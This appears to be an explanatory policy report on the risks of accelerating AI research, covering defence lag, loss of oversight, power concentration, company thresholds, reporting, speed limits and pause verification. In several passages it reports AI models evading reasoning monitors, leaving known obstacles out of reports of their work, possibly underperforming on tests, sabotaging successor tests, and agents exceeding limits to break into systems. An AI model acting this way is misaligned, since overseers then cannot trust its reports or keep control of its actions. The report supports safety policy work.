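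## What would a rapid acceleration put at risk, and what can be done about it?

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, so governments can't time their preparations to a date, but they can prepare for the effects of a rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that acceleration might bring medical cures years or decades earlier, and slowing AI down would delay them. But they also think acceleration could leave society too little time to adapt, weaken people's control over AI research and give a few people or states overwhelming power.

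### Defences that take longer than threats

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient.

Suppose it takes a year to design either a virus or a vaccine, and another year to produce and distribute the vaccine. If AI makes design ten times as fast, an attacker could design ten viruses in the time it takes to produce and distribute one vaccine. Faster progress also leaves developers less time to stop people from misusing one model before the next, more dangerous one is ready.

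Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about computer security, where AI can help fix software as well as attack it. But people can still slow the defence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that patching them then became the bottleneck. The delay matters because an attacker may need only one unpatched vulnerability.

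### Research that people can't follow

As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. AI researchers may also far outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. An AI agent generates roughly 500,000 tokens when attempting a research task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models.

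That would leave no computing power for customers. But even 1% of the computing power would be enough to run 200,000 AI researchers, and leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

Some of the AI's work could damage later models. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI warns that a model could alter test results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no harm at the time. For example, a model that tends to hide its failures might help write the tests for its successor. If the tests miss the same tendency, the successor inherits it and then does even more of the research.

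Anthropic warns that faults that are rare today could become more common and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also considers a better outcome, in which models are good enough at research to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop if they can't. Chan and colleagues think losing control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

Companies can use AI to check AI, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs were ordinary mistakes; deliberate sabotage would probably be harder to find. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It also reports that the newer model is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it describes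 its work. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and some broke into other organisations' systems.

### A lead of a few months

Suppose two AI developers are three months apart and both triple their algorithmic efficiency every year. The leader's algorithms are then about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If both progress ten times as fast but stay three months apart, the leader's algorithms will be about 16 times as efficient as its rival's.

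States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them is far more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A rival that expected this might attack first, so fear of an intelligence explosion could start a war even if one never happened.

The balance of power within a country could shift too. A leader who wants to seize power currently needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, their refusal would matter much less.

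### Reasons to expect less danger

AI may become superhuman in a few narrow fields first, which would give society more time. New technologies also need experiments, specialised materials and often regulatory approval. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

However, slow physical work delays defences as well as threats. It protects us most against weapons that need large factories, and much less against software or a virus that spreads by itself.

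AI could also speed up safety research, as Anthropic's experiment with weak and strong models suggests. But safety research may fall behind if much of it is hard to score, or if companies use most of their chips to make models more capable.

A small lead matters less if others catch up quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

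### Danger without an explosion

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that the time needed to develop better AI could fall from months to seconds. Long training runs make this very unlikely any time soon, but much smaller speedups could be dangerous.

Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at today's pace, and a country needs those two years to prepare for it. If AI progress becomes three times as fast and stays at that speed, the capability will arrive in eight months. The country will be unprepared for the next 16 months, even though progress didn't keep accelerating.

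A smaller speed-up may already have happened. *2027*, by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If this second-hand figure is right and the pace holds, progress that used to take two years would take about 13 months.

The dangers can also arise without full automation. People can lose track of research as soon as AI produces more than they can check, even if they still choose every research direction. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, people keep that role while AI lets a company of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic warns that the same technology could help a government watch its whole population or manipulate each person individually.

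### What the companies' thresholds require

The main AI companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds for AI that improves AI. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for models that could create unprecedented new ones. The table summarises the 2025 thresholds in OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

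| Company | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical: AI fully automates AI R&D, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Adequate safeguards during development too |
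| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Better security and a case that the risks from the model's own goals are acceptable |
| Anthropic | AI dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute | Stronger security still |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strong security and a review of the safety case |
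| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still, and a review of the safety case |

Some of these thresholds measure who does the work and others measure how fast AI improves. A company short of chips could therefore automate all its research without crossing a speed threshold.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, no model in that family reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High. thezvi quotes wording that describes Astra as the first model meeting the High threshold that OpenAI has released outside the company.

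OpenAI's tests for this threshold included finding out why research experiments had failed, writing faster code for chips, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. These tests reveal little about whether Astra can choose good research questions, an ability the High threshold doesn't require.

OpenAI was able to release Astra despite the High rating because the framework requires only adequate safeguards. OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend. Thezvi doubts these measures would be enough when it matters most.

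In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It based this judgement partly on the small staff survey that METR criticised. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its thresholds in the table may no longer apply. In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's thresholds. Both companies set their own thresholds, ran their own assessments and could change the rules afterwards.

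### Making companies report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports from companies at the frontier of AI R&D. These would cover:

- how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers
- how much of its research AI produces, and how fast its algorithms are improving
- how staff supervise AI that does research, and any incidents involving it

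The spending figures would help outsiders estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, and how strong the feedback is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* likewise recommends tracking how much companies spend on compute compared with staff, and incidents in which AI subverts human control. Companies could also report their generation times.

Current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Even with better rules, a company could choose flattering definitions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

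Reporting is the easiest of the proposals to defend, because it would be useful whether or not AI progress accelerates, and it doesn't require companies to stop anything. But reporting can't slow a dangerous acceleration unless someone has the power to act on the reports.

### Limiting the speed

A government could limit how quickly a company's AI becomes more capable, for example to five points per quarter on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has recently risen by about 3.5 points a quarter, so the limit would have no effect at that pace. If the pace doubled, a company that gained seven points in a quarter would have to wait about five more weeks before using its new model.

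The limit would have to cover internal use. If it applied only to public releases, a company could keep using each new model to build the next one, and the public would find out later.

It would also need tests in which models can't hide their abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi suspects this made it underperform on some biology tests. A limit based on test results could give a company or a model a reason to score badly.

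A government could require particular safety measures before development continues, instead of limiting its speed directly. Chan and colleagues suggest robust monitoring of automated research as one condition. They also recommend developing ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and running some automated researchers on networks with no outside connection.

OpenAI already does some of this voluntarily. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and training frontier models without live internet access. These measures show that a company can slow down for safety, but OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

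Laws would be harder to reverse, but governments could abuse the power those laws gave them. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite. This would increase the risk of concentrated power, which the rules were partly meant to reduce.

### An agreed option to pause

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

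Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more gradual route in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step is to have independent evaluators inside companies, which a company can arrange on its own. Coordination across the industry would come next, followed by coordination between countries.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, who replied, "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic doesn't really want a pause and is promoting itself before selling shares to the public. They may be right about Anthropic, but this doesn't settle whether a pause would be a good idea.

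A more important objection is that the most careful companies might stop while others continued. Anthropic accepts that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Chips could also accumulate during a pause. If total computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would be about eleven times as large after two years, and AI might improve very suddenly when the pause ended. Developers would need to have made enough progress on safety by then, or to restart gradually.

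### How could anyone check?

The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic agrees that it would be hard to enforce. Training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who secretly continued them could take the lead.

Inspectors could find most large data centres by their buildings and electricity use. But they would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can serve customers, run experiments or train a new model.

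The software loop is especially hard to detect because it needs no new buildings. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on the size of training runs. If efficiency tripled every year, a run that needed 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limit over time or restrict research as well as training.

Countries have solved hard verification problems before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors check that the other side was destroying its missiles. Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build, which is a reason to start working on verification well before anyone needs a pause. Reporting rules and inspectors could give countries some of the experience they would need.

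A country can start on other preparations without relying on rivals to keep an agreement. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, better medical defences against biological attacks, legal limits on how governments use AI, and citizen access to AI that can help expose abuses. All of these would still be useful if AI progress never accelerated.
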